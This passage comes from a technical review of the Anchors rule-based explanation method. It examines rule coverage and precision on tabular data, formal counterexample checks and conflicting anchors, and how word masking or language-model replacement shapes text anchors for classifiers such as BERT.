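Better bin edges would not solve the whole problem, because each predicate concerns only one feature. Suppose a bank approves a loan whenever the applicant's income exceeds their debt, with both scaled from 0 to 1 and applicants spread evenly over all combinations. On a graph of income against debt, the approved applicants fill the triangle on one side of a diagonal boundary. A rule can only mark out a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, so it cannot match that triangle.

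The largest rectangle that fits in the triangle is "income above 0.5 and debt below 0.5". It contains a quarter of all applicants, or half of those approved. Two smaller triangles remain, and the largest rectangle in each covers half of that triangle. Three rules cover 75% of approved applicants, seven cover 87.5% and 31 cover about 97%. The bank's policy is a single comparison, but the rectangles shrink as they approach the diagonal, and no finite number of them fills the triangle.

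Bins make this worse. If the software divides both features into quarters, an applicant whose income and debt fall in the same quarter has no anchor at a threshold of 0.95. Even if rules can combine neighbouring quarters, the most precise rule for that applicant has a precision of about 0.92. This affects one approved applicant in four, and adding predicates does not help because the rules already use both features. With tenths instead of quarters, every approved applicant has a rule with a precision of at least 0.95.

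With more features, boxes cover even less of the space. A box that spans 80% of the range of each of 20 features contains about 1.2% of the space. *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2024) studies the related problem of finding the largest box in which a simple local model closely matches a complex one. It reports that with 10 to 30 continuous features, even the largest box covers only a tiny part of the space.

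They also prove that, in the worst case, finding a box close to the largest requires on the order of "D choose D/2" model evaluations, where D is the number of features. This binomial coefficient is 252 for 10 features, 184,756 for 20 and about 155 million for 30. An explainer that uses fewer evaluations may therefore return a much smaller box than necessary.

Slanted boundaries do not always lead to narrow rules. Logistic regression usually has a slanted boundary because it adds up weighted features, yet it had the widest anchors on all three of Ribeiro and colleagues' datasets. One heavily weighted feature can be enough for a short rule, as the linear classifier with 1,000 features showed. Slanted boundaries lead to narrow rules when several features have similar weights, as income and debt do in the loan example.

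### Rare classes

Average coverage can hide a large difference between classes. Bodria and colleagues show two anchors for the same boosted-tree model of the adult data. The rule for a high earner has five conditions, including an age range and a minimum level of education, and its coverage is 0.01. The rule for a low earner has only two conditions, on education and marital status, and its coverage is 0.37. Their precision is almost the same, at 0.96 and 0.97.

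High earners make up about 24% of the adult data, so a rule for a high earner starts from a much lower precision than a rule for a low earner, as Seldon's income example showed. If these two rules were typical of their classes, the average coverage would be about 0.28, which describes neither class. A reader who saw only that average would greatly overestimate the coverage of a high earner's rule.

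Class balance may also explain why studies of the same dataset disagree. For a random forest on the adult data, *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* reports an average anchor coverage of 0.36, several times the figures Ribeiro and colleagues found. But Ribeiro and colleagues say they trained their boosted trees on balanced versions of the data. In balanced data, low income is no longer the majority class, so the wide rules for predicting it, which raise the average coverage, are harder to find.

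In *DTOR*, Crupi, Regoli and colleagues (2024) tested Anchors on a much rarer class, the unusual records that an anomaly detector flags for review. One dataset was a table of 26 features from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They set the precision threshold at only 0.5, which they considered adequate for unbalanced data. When an isolation forest flagged about 5% of the records, Anchors produced a valid rule for just 6% of the 50 test records. When a different detector flagged about half of the records, Anchors produced a rule for every test record.

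The missing rules are less of a failure than they appear. Crupi and colleagues suggest that they belong to normal records, for which the empty rule already passes. This fits the numbers, since 6% of 50 records is three, about as many anomalies as we would expect in the sample.

The rules for those few records are the greater concern. Their average precision was 0.54 and their coverage rounded to zero. The average length over all 50 records was 0.40 predicates. If records without a rule count as zero, the three rules averaged between six and seven predicates. An auditor would have to read all of a rule's predicates to learn that similar records are anomalies slightly more often than not.

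### Stricter thresholds

*ReasonX* (2026) measures the effect of the threshold directly, using 100 test rows from the adult data:

| Precision threshold | Average rule length | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.62 | 0.234 |
| 0.90 | 1.72 | 0.225 |
| 0.95 | 2.66 | 0.174 |

Raising the precision threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 makes little difference, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 adds almost one predicate on average and cuts coverage by over a fifth. This is probably because a rule can only grow by whole predicates. If one predicate raises the precision of a low-income prediction from 0.76 to 0.92, the rule passes at both 0.80 and 0.90 but needs a second predicate at 0.95.

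Rules that guarantee the prediction are much longer and narrower than anchors, at least for a large ensemble. In the random-forest experiments of *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, anchors on the adult data had an average of 3.07 conditions and a coverage of 0.36. PyXAI's sufficient reasons for the same forest had an average of 18.8 conditions and a coverage of 0.03. Several of those conditions can be splits on the same feature, so the lengths are not strictly comparable, but the twelvefold difference in coverage does not depend on how conditions are counted.

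### Wider tables

A table with many columns does not necessarily produce long rules. For random forests, the same experiments found these averages for anchors on some of the wider tables:

| Dataset | Features | Conditions | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card clients | 23 | 1.57 | 0.61 |
| Kidney disease | 24 | 2.31 | 0.05 |
| Radar returns | 34 | 2.94 | 0.03 |
| Chess endgames | 36 | 3.78 | 0.13 |

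The rules stay short, but on the kidney and radar data they apply to very few rows. A reader who looked only at a rule's length would miss this, because a rule with two or three conditions seems likely to apply widely.

Rules for health records can be both short and fairly wide. Duell (2021), in *A Comparative Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, trained boosted trees on synthetic records of lung-cancer patients with about 25 features each. For one patient whom the model predicted to have died, the anchor was a single condition, a code showing that the cancer had spread, with a precision of 0.96 and a coverage of 0.22. Duell chose this patient as a demonstration, so the rule may not be typical.

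The longest anchors, on average, were for models trained with LightGBM, a widely used program for boosted trees. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* reports an average of 93.6 conditions per anchor on the adult data and 142 on the credit-card data, both with a coverage of 0.01. Coverage was measured on samples of 100 rows, so these anchors typically applied to one row in each sample, presumably the one they explained. The tables have only 12 and 23 features, so the counts are too high even if each range counts as two conditions. The conditions may be on the separate yes-or-no columns that many programs create for each value of a categorical feature.

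The paper suggests that the precision requirement forced the rules to be more specific. But the random forest had to meet the same requirement, and its anchors on the adult data had about three conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues' boosted trees had anchors that covered nearly 10% of adult test rows. The cause is therefore more likely to be something in the LightGBM set-up than boosted trees in general, and the figure of 142 is weak evidence about how long anchors normally become.

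Time and memory also become obstacles on the widest tables. Crupi and colleagues included a dataset of molecules with 168 features. With the isolation forest, Anchors produced a valid rule for only one of the 50 test molecules, after about 88 minutes. That rule had 21 predicates, judging by the reported average length, and a coverage of 0.01. With the detector that flagged about half of the molecules, the rules averaged 1.72 predicates and had a coverage of 0.27, so the number of columns alone does not explain the 21-predicate rule.

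On their widest table, with 279 features from heart patients, Anchors ran out of memory before returning any rules. The same happened in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* with a census table of only 40 features but nearly 300,000 rows, on a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory.

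## Do short rules on tabular data keep their promise?

Anchors gives each rule a precision, such as 0.97, estimated from altered rows, but readers will want to apply the rule to other people. To check how well this works on real data, Ribeiro and colleagues took the test rows that satisfied each anchor in their coverage experiment and counted how often the classifier gave them the label in the rule. The averages for the nine combinations of dataset and classifier ran from 93.4% to 99.7%, against a threshold of 95%. Only two were below the threshold, both on the recidivism data. Individual rules can still miss the threshold when the average meets it. For example, if half of the anchors hold in every case and the other half in 91% of cases, the average is 95.5%.

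Later studies checked rules against every possible combination of feature values, including combinations that appear in no dataset, and found far more exceptions.

### Counting every combination

A table with twelve features that each take five values has about 244 million possible rows, too many to try one by one for hundreds of rules. In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (2019), Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues instead turned the classifier into a logical formula and used a program that estimates how many solutions a formula has.

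The study used binarised neural networks, in which every weight and every signal between neurons is either +1 or −1. Each neuron multiplies its incoming signals by their weights, adds up the results, and outputs +1 if the sum reaches a threshold. The sum is always a whole number, so a fractional threshold can be rounded up without changing the output. With five inputs, weights of +1 and a threshold of 0.4, the sum must be at least 1, so at least three of the five signals must be +1. Logic can express "at least three of these five are true", so the whole network can be written as a long formula made up of such statements. For the adult data, the formula had about 50,000 variables and 202,000 clauses.

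Narodytska and colleagues combined this formula with two others, one for the anchor and one for the set of valid inputs. The precision of a rule A for a prediction y is then a ratio of two counts:

precision(A) = (valid inputs that satisfy A and receive the label y) / (valid inputs that satisfy A)

Exact counting was too slow, so the researchers used an approximate counter, ApproxMC3. At the settings they chose, it guarantees only an 80% probability that a count is within a factor of 1.8 of the true value. In practice, its errors are much smaller, around 4% in earlier tests.

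They trained a network on each of the adult, lending and recidivism datasets, and generated anchors for 300 random test inputs per dataset with a threshold of 0.95. The average precision that Anchors reported was over 0.99. The table shows how far the counted precision differed from the reported one, on average:

| Dataset | Gap over all combinations | Gap near the explained case |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |
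| Recidivism | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Adult | 0.34 | 0.20 |

On the adult data, rules with a reported precision of about 0.99 held for only about 65% of the combinations they covered. The lending rules held for about 86%.

The last column counts only inputs that agree with the explained case on at least half of the features outside the rule. Anchors is a local method, so Narodytska and colleagues expected it to do better on these inputs, and it did, especially on the adult data. But this definition of "near" is loose. If ten yes-or-no features remain outside the rule, 72% of the qualifying inputs differ from the explained case in four or five of them.

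Most of the gap between Anchors' precision estimates and the counted values probably comes from the choice of inputs rather than from sampling error. Anchors takes the free features from real rows, so common values remain common, while the count gives every value the same weight. Narodytska and colleagues point out that ordinary random sampling can also estimate the precision accurately when all combinations are valid. They used a counter so that the method would also work when inputs must meet extra constraints.

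Suppose a classifier predicts a high income for anyone with a large capital gain. Capital gain has three levels, and 3% of people have a large one. If a rule explaining a low-income prediction doesn't include capital gain, it loses about 3 percentage points of precision on Anchors' altered rows. Over all combinations of feature values, it loses about 33 points, because a third of the combinations include a large gain. Both figures are correct, but only the first estimates how often the rule will fail among people like those in the table.

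### Searching for a single exception

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, tested whether a rule has any exceptions. They studied boosted trees, with 50 trees per class and a depth of three. They encoded each path through a tree as a statement, "if these conditions hold, this tree adds this score", and the model predicts the class with the highest total score. A solver then searches for an input that satisfies the anchor but gets a different prediction. If none exists, the anchor is a sufficient reason, which means it guarantees the prediction.

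They tested an anchor for every distinct row of five datasets. Two of these, compas (records of criminal defendants) and german (records of credit applicants), were new.

| Dataset | Distinct rows | Anchors with a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | 4,414 | 3.0% |
| Adult | 5,579 | 80.5% |
| Compas | 778 | 84.4% |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 99.4% |
| German | 1,000 | 99.7% |

The lending result shows that a very short rule can hold without exception. The anchors there averaged only 1.3 predicates, yet 97% of them had no exceptions and needed every predicate to avoid them, probably because a single feature often determines the outcome.

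A rule fails this test if it has even one exception among millions of inputs, so the other four figures do not mean that the rules are usually wrong. A rule with a precision of 97% meets Anchors' requirement but still fails the test. Since the search can stop as soon as a rule reaches 95%, most of its rules should have some exceptions.

The critics reply that the 2018 paper describes anchors in stronger terms, as rules under which changes to the other features "do not matter". *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) quotes this description and argues that, if it were true, every anchor would be an abductive explanation. However, the next sentence of the 2018 paper says that the prediction is "(almost) always the same", and the formal definition requires only a precision of τ. The critics are right that the informal description could mislead a reader, but their test does not show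 that anchors fall short of the definition.

Some exceptions are also real cases. Ignatiev and colleagues give an example from a table of zoo animals, using a classifier made of seven trees, one per class, each testing a single feature. It classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and the anchor has four predicates, about hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad in the same table satisfies all four, but the classifier labels it an amphibian. The classifier decides between these two classes by tail and venom, which the anchor leaves out. The pit viper has both, so "reptile" scores 0.029 and "amphibian" −0.055. The toad has neither, so "amphibian" scores 0.008 and "reptile" −0.045.

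None of the seven trees tests for hair or teeth, so half of this rule concerns features that the classifier does not use. The rule might still have high precision, because few animals in the table are like the toad. But it would mislead a reader about how the classifier recognises reptiles.

### Combinations that never occur

The main defence of Anchors is that precision is only meaningful relative to a distribution, and that a uniform distribution over all combinations of feature values is a poor choice. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018), itself a paper on logical explanations, describes an anchor as a probabilistic extension of a sufficient reason, with the missing features filled in "according to some distribution". A check of all combinations in the adult data includes husbands who have never married and wives who are male,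 and a rule that fails only for these combinations will never mislead anyone about a real person.

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, measured how much this matters. The team included all three researchers behind the counterexample check. From each dataset, they extracted if-then rules that hold in every row, such as "if the relationship is husband, the marital status is married". They then repeated the search for counterexamples while excluding any input that broke one of these rules. The experiment covered 62 versions of 24 datasets, and the table shows the average share of anchors with no counterexample:

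| Classifier | All combinations | Impossible ones excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Decision lists | 24.0% | 73.9% |
| Boosted trees | 13.9% | 73.0% |
| Binarised neural networks | 6.6% | 70.1% |

About two thirds of the anchors that failed the original check therefore did so only because of combinations of feature values that the data rule out. This strongly supports the defence and means that the 2019 counterexample rates greatly exaggerate the problem for real cases. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* acknowledges that the results are less negative with background knowledge, but still expresses doubt that such explanations can make AI systems trustworthy.

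Even so, more than a quarter of the anchors failed. These failures are hard to interpret, because an anchor still fails the test if any exception is possible, however rare. The filter may also exclude too much. The average extracted rule held for over 99% of unseen rows, but each dataset had about 2,000 rules. Even if each rule fails for under 1% of new people, many people could break at least one, and the filter would treat them as impossible.

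Yu and colleagues ran the same test on SHAP, a method that gives each feature a weight. They treated the features whose weights supported the prediction as the explanation. With impossible combinations excluded, 92% to 95% of these explanations had no counterexample. But an explanation that includes every supporting feature can be long, and fixing more features makes it easier to rule out counterexamples, so this result doesn't make SHAP a better source of short rules.

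A more direct test of the defence would measure a rule's precision over the combinations of feature values that can occur, instead of searching for single exceptions. The formula that Narodytska and colleagues used can include constraints that exclude impossible combinations, but their experiments restricted inputs only by their distance from the explained case.

The defence has a weakness too, because Anchors also tests its rules on impossible people. It takes the free features together from one real row, which preserves the links among them, but the values fixed by the rule may not fit the rest of that row. Suppose a classifier predicts a high income for married people and a low income for everyone else. Marital status has seven values, half of the people in the table are married, and so is every husband. The rule "husband" then has three different precisions:

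- Over all combinations, it is 1/7, or about 0.14.
- On Anchors' altered rows, it is about 0.5, because the marital status comes from a random person.
- Among real husbands, it is 1.

Anchors would reject this rule, although it is true of every husband in the table, and would add the predicate "married". The method may have done the same in the near-boundary income prediction.

### Precision among real cases

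Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define precision on the distribution of cases the classifier will receive in practice. In one of their examples, boosted trees predict a low income for a 38-year-old farm worker. With a threshold of 0.95, the anchor requires an education level of nine or lower on the dataset's scale, no capital gains, and an "fnlwgt" value of at most 116,736. Of the 1,690 test rows that satisfy this rule, 1,655 (98%) receive the same prediction.

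By this measure the rule works, but it is still an odd explanation. "Fnlwgt" is a statistical weight that the census bureau uses to scale its sample up to the population, so a farm worker could not recognise it as a reason. With a threshold of only 0.5, Anchors found a shorter rule that applied to 7,438 test rows and was right about 95% of them. The rule found with the stricter threshold was three percentage points more precise but applied to less than a quarter as many rows.

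Precision among real cases can also change when the population does. Suppose a rule covers 1,000 people and is correct for 950 of them. If the kind of person it gets wrong becomes three times as common, the rule will be correct for 950 people out of 1,100, and its precision will fall from 95% to 86% with no change to the rule or the classifier. Dasgupta and colleagues split the adult data into two groups with different shares of high earners, and measured how often people with the same explanation received the same prediction. Anchors scored 0.934 in one group, the best of four methods, but SHAP scored highest in the other, at 0.885. The researchers advise users to check explanations on the population they intend to use them for.

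Long, narrow anchors are hard to check as well as hard to use. If a rule covers 1% of people, a test set of 100 rows has about a 37% chance of containing nobody else it applies to. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that when every input receives its own explanation, no finite sample can show whether the explanations are faithful.

Precision on fresh real cases is the best evidence for a loan officer who wants to know how a classifier treats typical applicants, and most published anchors do well by that standard. Formal checks are more useful when unusual combinations of feature values may start to appear, for example because applicants change their answers to get approved. A solver can find a combination that breaks the rule, which random sampling might miss. But the solver needs access to the model's internals, and these experiments used small models, such as networks with about 25 neurons per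 layer.

*Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) takes a middle position. Its method learns the joint distribution of the features from the data, then uses it to calculate the average output of a forest of decision trees when only some features are known. This avoids giving impossible combinations of features the same weight as realistic ones, but any guarantee depends on how well the learned distribution matches the population.

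### When two anchors disagree

Conflicting anchors are a separate problem because readers can detect the error without access to the model, by seeing that two rules predicting opposite outcomes apply to the same person.

Ribeiro and colleagues expected few conflicts between anchors because each anchor has high precision and because the procedure that selects a small set of anchors to show users favours rules with little overlap. They suggested that if a conflict did occur, the software should alert the user and perhaps raise the precision threshold.

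*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* tested this by generating anchors for the whole validation set and taking every pair of rules with different predictions. A solver then determined whether any input could satisfy both rules. The table shows the share of these opposed pairs that conflicted:

| Classifier | Recidivism | Lending | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 7.81% | 9.38% | 7.86% |
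| Boosted trees | 0.31% | 2.47% | 4.03% |
| Random forest | 0.25% | 1.18% | 3.27% |
| Neural network | 0.52% | 1.07% | 3.61% |

On the adult data, every classifier had more than 2,500 conflicting pairs of rules. But the percentages are shares of pairs, not of rules. The boosted trees on the lending data had 260 rules and 384 conflicts. One flawed rule can conflict with dozens of others, so a few rules could account for all 384.

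The paper suggests that more accurate classifiers have fewer conflicts. The adult results fit this idea, but on the lending data, logistic regression had the most conflicts despite almost exactly matching the best model's test accuracy, and the neural network had the fewest despite being the least accurate.

The width of the rules may be a better explanation. Two rules can both apply to some input unless they set incompatible conditions on a feature, such as "credit score at most 649" and "credit score above 699". A short rule mentions few features, so it is less likely to be incompatible with another rule. Logistic regression had the widest anchors on all three datasets in the 2018 experiments, and it had the most conflicts on all three here. If this is right, the qualities that make a rule easy to use also make conflicts more likely.

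Conflicts were surprisingly rare. Two rules with different predictions and no features in common always conflict under this test, yet more than 90% of pairs with opposite predictions avoided conflict because their conditions on at least one feature were incompatible. Anchors for opposite predictions must therefore usually share features, such as credit score or marital status.

The test also counts conflicts between rules that no real person would satisfy together. Its background knowledge covers only one feature at a time. It includes the fact that a length of 17 cannot also be above 30, but not that husbands are male. A rule for husbands and an opposing rule for women would count as a conflict even if nobody in the data satisfied both. The percentages therefore measure how often two rules could disagree in principle, while Ribeiro and colleagues were writing about rules that apply to the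 same test case.

High precision limits how many real people any two rules can conflict on, but the exceptions add up when there are many rules. If two opposed rules each cover 10% of people and are wrong about 5% of those, at most 1% of people can satisfy both, because at least one rule must be wrong about each of them. With 100 such rules, the average person satisfies ten, and the average number of wrong rules per person is 0.5. With ten rules, it is only 0.05. The 2025 experiment used all the anchors instead of a small selected set, so it challenges the first of the two reasons for expecting few conflicts but does not test the second.

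### The missing theory for tables

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, describe their work as the first theoretical analysis of Anchors, and it covers only text. There seems to be no equivalent for tabular data, where no published theorem identifies the predicates that Anchors will select, even for a simple linear classifier.

Tables are probably harder to analyse than masked texts, in which each word outside the rule varies independently. The features in a real row depend on each other, in ways that differ between datasets. A theorem would need assumptions about those dependencies and about the bins for numerical columns.

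The closest result, by Dasgupta and colleagues, applies to any rule with a clear range, including anchors on tables. They show how to estimate the average precision of a set of explanations from a sample of real cases, and prove a bound on the error. The bound is very cautious. For the 378 anchors that the 2025 study found for logistic regression on the adult data, it requires about 370,000 rows to guarantee a typical error of 0.22, and the adult dataset has fewer than 50,000. The estimates converge faster in practice. In a test with a decision tree of 2,048 leaves, where the true value was 1, about 4,300 rows brought the estimate to 0.9. But the method only measures rules an explainer has already returned, and can't predict which ones it will return.

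The theorems about δ-sufficient reasons provide little information about the rule that the Anchors search will return on a real table. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) still places Anchors between the probabilistic methods, which have guarantees, and methods that work on any black box "but only heuristically".

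## What happens when text anchors are tested by masking words?

Ribeiro and colleagues designed Anchors to test text rules on coherent sentences, with similar words replacing the missing ones, but their code inserts the placeholder "UNK" by default. The official release that Lopardo and colleagues examined in February 2023 did not include the similar-word method. Its only alternative to the placeholder was to let BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, choose the replacements. Seldon's Alibi library offers the similar-word method but also uses the placeholder by default.

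Lopardo and colleagues studied the placeholder because they believe most users keep the default settings. If they are right, most text anchors describe how a classifier labels sentences with many words replaced by it.

### Coin tosses on a sentence

Lopardo and colleagues illustrate the default procedure with the sentence "the quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". Suppose the rule to test is {lazy}. The code makes n copies of the sentence. For each of the other eight words, it draws a number from a binomial distribution with n trials and probability 1/2, picks that many copies at random, and replaces the word with "UNK" in those copies. One copy might become "the quick brown UNK jumps over the lazy UNK". The classifier then labels every copy, and the labels are used to estimate the rule's precision.

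This is the same as tossing a fair coin for every free word in every copy. The binomial draw returns B with probability C(n, B)/2^n, where C(n, B) is the number of possible sets of B copies out of n. The code then picks one of those sets at random, so each particular set has an overall probability of 1/2^n, as it would with n coin tosses.

With eight free words, there are 256 equally likely ways to mask a copy. On average four words are masked, and about six copies out of seven have at least three masked. The share of masked words varies less in long documents. The Yelp reviews that Lopardo and colleagues used average 133 words, and if a rule fixes three of them, about 99% of the copies have between 50 and 80 words masked. Copies that are close to the original or nearly empty practically never occur.

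LIME alters text similarly, but removes all occurrences of a word together. In the fox sentence, it deletes both instances of "the" or neither. Anchors masks each instance independently with probability one half, so at least one "the" remains in three out of four copies on average. The more often a word occurs, the less likely Anchors is to mask every instance, which is why repeated words can be left out of a rule.

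### What a list of words cannot express

A text anchor is a rule that requires only that certain words be present, so it cannot specify their order. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey, places Anchors among the least abstract kinds of explanation because such explanations have to refer to specific words.

The 2018 paper gives {not, bad} as an anchor for a positive label. Both words also appear in "The acting is bad and the plot is not much better", which a good classifier should label negative. Masking could not reveal this problem, because every altered copy of "This movie is not bad" keeps "not" directly before "bad". The anchor's precision was measured on sentences where the two words form a phrase, but the rule shown to the reader applies wherever both words occur. Replacing the other words with similar ones would not help, because "not"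 and "bad" would stay in place.

The limitation comes from the choice of predicates, which a designer can change. To explain a program that labels words as nouns or verbs, Ribeiro and colleagues allowed predicates about the neighbouring words. In "I went to a play yesterday", the anchor for labelling "play" as a noun was that the previous word is a determiner, such as "a" or "the". This rule captures context that a list of words would miss.

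Masking also can't show that a prediction depends on a word's absence. Suppose a classifier labels a review negative if it contains "refund" and positive otherwise. A review without that word is labeled positive because "refund" is missing. Masking only removes words, so every altered copy also lacks "refund" and is labeled positive, which gives the empty rule a precision of 1. The explanation would be blank, and a reader might conclude that the classifier labels everything positive.

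Masking can also separate a word from the context that gives it meaning. If the rule under test is {bad}, half of the copies of "This movie is not bad" lose "not". The classifier will probably label those copies negative, and the search will correctly add "not" to the rule. But in a long review, the verdict may depend on a dozen pairs like "not bad", and random masking breaks most of them. When the label changes, it's hard to tell whether masking removed evidence the classifier needed or left misleading fragments.

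### Confident answers to nonsense

Neural networks can make very confident predictions from fragments that mean nothing to people. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the words that seemed least important to a prediction, as long as the prediction stayed the same. They gave one model a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" When they cut the question down to the single word "did", the model still gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

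Feng and colleagues found this on three tasks. Questions about a paragraph shrank to an average of 2.3 words, questions about a photograph also to 2.3, and sentences in a test of logical inference to 1.5. People answered 41% of the shortened questions about photographs correctly, compared with 76% of the full questions. When people saw a shortened input next to one with words deleted at random, they had almost no preference.

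By the usual standard of brevity, {did} is an ideal explanation, because that one word is enough to keep the answer when the rest of the question is removed. Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, since nobody had trained the models to be unsure about nonsense. After that training, the shortest questions about paragraphs that kept the answer grew from an average of 2.3 words to 5.0, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. The earlier questions were therefore so short partly because of how the models were trained.

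These models are now old, but Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, found related problems in BERT. An input is out-of-distribution if it is unlike anything in the training data, as masked sentences usually are. A common objection to such inputs is that the model would have answered differently if it had been trained on them. Hase and colleagues think this objection is too weak, because training on masked sentences would produce a different model from the one being explained.

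Their own argument is that the label a model gives a masked input can depend on chance. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative. Masking the word leaves only BERT's mask token, which never appeared in this training, so the label depends on accidents such as the random numbers used to initialise the network. An explanation based on that label partly reflects those accidents, although readers expect it to reflect what the model learned from its data.

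Two such models can have different anchors even if they give every real word the same label. Suppose both label "good" positive. If the first also labels the mask token positive, masking never changes its label, so the empty rule passes and the explanation is blank. If the second labels the mask token negative, the empty rule has a precision of only 1/2, and the anchor is {good}.

Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing words from the input of BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa. With each method, they removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of words and measured how far accuracy fell. Accuracy fell least when they used the mask token or hid the words from the model's attention mechanism. It fell further when they cut the words out or replaced them with zeros. Averaging the model's predictions over replacements proposed by a language model often gave accuracy more than ten percentage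 points below that of the best method.

That last result is surprising, because fluent replacements should look more natural than masked words. But accuracy is an imperfect measure of how natural an input looks. Masking only removes information, while a replacement can also change what the sentence means. If "a dull film" becomes "a lovely film", a changed label is not an error.

Training on masked text provides better evidence that unfamiliarity lowers accuracy. When Hase and colleagues added a randomly masked copy of every training example, accuracy on masked inputs rose by up to 22.9 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by 0.7 points on average. The masked test inputs contained no more information than before, so much of the original loss in accuracy must have come from their unfamiliarity.

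### Replacing words instead of masking them

Many simple classifiers avoid this problem because they count words and ignore their order. "UNK" is not in their vocabulary, so masking a word has the same effect as deleting it, and the altered copy is equivalent to a shorter review. The choice of replacement can still change the anchor for these classifiers.

Seldon's *Anchor explanations for movie sentiment* demonstrates this with a logistic regression on word counts. It labels the following review negative: "a visually flashy but narratively opaque and emotionally vapid exercise in style and mystification". Seldon explained this prediction five times, changing only how Alibi fills the holes:

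| Replacement | Anchor | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| "UNK" | flashy | 0.99 |
| Similar words | exercise, vapid | 0.99 |
| Only the 20 most similar words, favouring the closest | exercise, flashy | 1.00 |
| Language model, all holes at once | exercise, flashy, opaque | 0.95 |
| Language model, one hole at a time | flashy, exercise, vapid | 0.96 |

The rule needs only one word when masked words become a placeholder, but three when a language model replaces them, even though the classifier and review are the same. This classifier ignores grammar, so broken grammar can't explain the difference. The rule probably needs more words because the replacements can add evidence of their own. Masking "vapid" only removes some negative evidence, while replacing it with "imaginative" also adds positive evidence. The rule then needs more negative words to outweigh any positive evidence the replacements might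 add.

"Exercise" is in every anchor except the default one. The word sounds neutral, but the classifier has apparently learned to associate it with bad reviews. An explanation should expose this kind of quirk, but a user who ran only the default would not have seen it. The classifier correctly labels 98% of its training reviews and only 76% of new ones, so it has probably learned many such quirks.

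The similar-word method also produces less coherent sentences than the 2018 paper suggests. Seldon's altered sentences include phrases such as "narratively smoothness" and "near style and diction". One cause may be that the paper's method picks similar words more often than dissimilar ones, while Alibi by default picks among the 100 most similar words with equal probability. Users can shorten this list or make the most similar words more likely, as Seldon did for the third row of the table.

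A language model takes the surrounding words into account, and Seldon's guide to Anchors describes two ways to use one. Filling in all the masked words at once is faster, but the model then chooses each word without knowing the others, which produced the phrase "socially an exercise in style". Filling them in one at a time avoids such clashes but takes much more computing time. To save time with the faster option, Alibi can make ten masked versions of the text and fill in each one ten times. The resulting 100 samples are less varied than samples from 100 masked versions, so the estimated precision is probably less reliable.

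Users can also change the probability of masking. Suppose a review stays positive as long as at least one of three words is left unmasked. At the default of 0.5, all three are masked in one copy out of eight, so the empty rule has a precision of 0.875 and fails. At 0.2, all three are masked in fewer than one copy in a hundred, and the empty rule passes. Lowering the probability gives shorter rules, but only because they are tested on copies with fewer masked words. Finally, users can list words that the program must never mask. In both language-model runs, Seldon protected "a", "and", "but" and "in".

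Lopardo and colleagues compared the placeholder with BERT more systematically. They had derived a prediction of which words Anchors picks when it uses the placeholder, and they tested whether it still held when BERT chose the replacements, using 50 restaurant reviews and a small neural network. The overlap between the anchors and the predicted words was 0.83 on average, where 1 means the two sets are identical and 0 means they share no words. With the placeholder, the overlap had been 0.68 for the same type of network on the full set of reviews. Explanations took ten times as long to compute with BERT, and the anchors were longer.

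They describe this agreement as somewhat surprising. It is reassuring about which words come first, but it does not show that the two methods return the same anchor. For an anchor of k words, the comparison uses the top k predicted words, so {great} and {great, fine} can both score 1. The test was also easy, because the reviews average only 11 words and the network works from word counts, so broken grammar could not affect its predictions.

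### Sufficient word sets for language models

Models that read words in context are a harder test. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, explained BERT's predictions on two standard datasets. IMDB consists of long film reviews labelled positive or negative. SNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They masked every word outside each explanation and checked whether BERT's label stayed the same.

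They ran Anchors with the placeholder and with similar words as replacements. They also tested SIS, a 2019 method that searches for small sufficient sets, and a version of BERT they had trained to output a sufficient set along with each prediction.

| Method | IMDB: text kept | IMDB: label unchanged | SNLI: text kept | SNLI: label unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors, placeholder | 1.1% | 39.6% | 10% | 40.2% |
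| Anchors, similar words | 1.2% | 23.4% | 18% | 33.9% |
| SIS | 22.6% | 97.9% | 12.7% | 49.3% |
| BERT trained to explain itself | 29.0% | 98.1% | 39% | 95.9% |

The anchors for IMDB film reviews are about three words long, in reviews of 250 words. When all other words are masked, the model keeps its original label in only 40% of cases. A model that gave every masked review the same label would match about half of its original predictions, because IMDB has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. On SNLI, which has three labels, that baseline is about a third, and the anchors barely exceed it.

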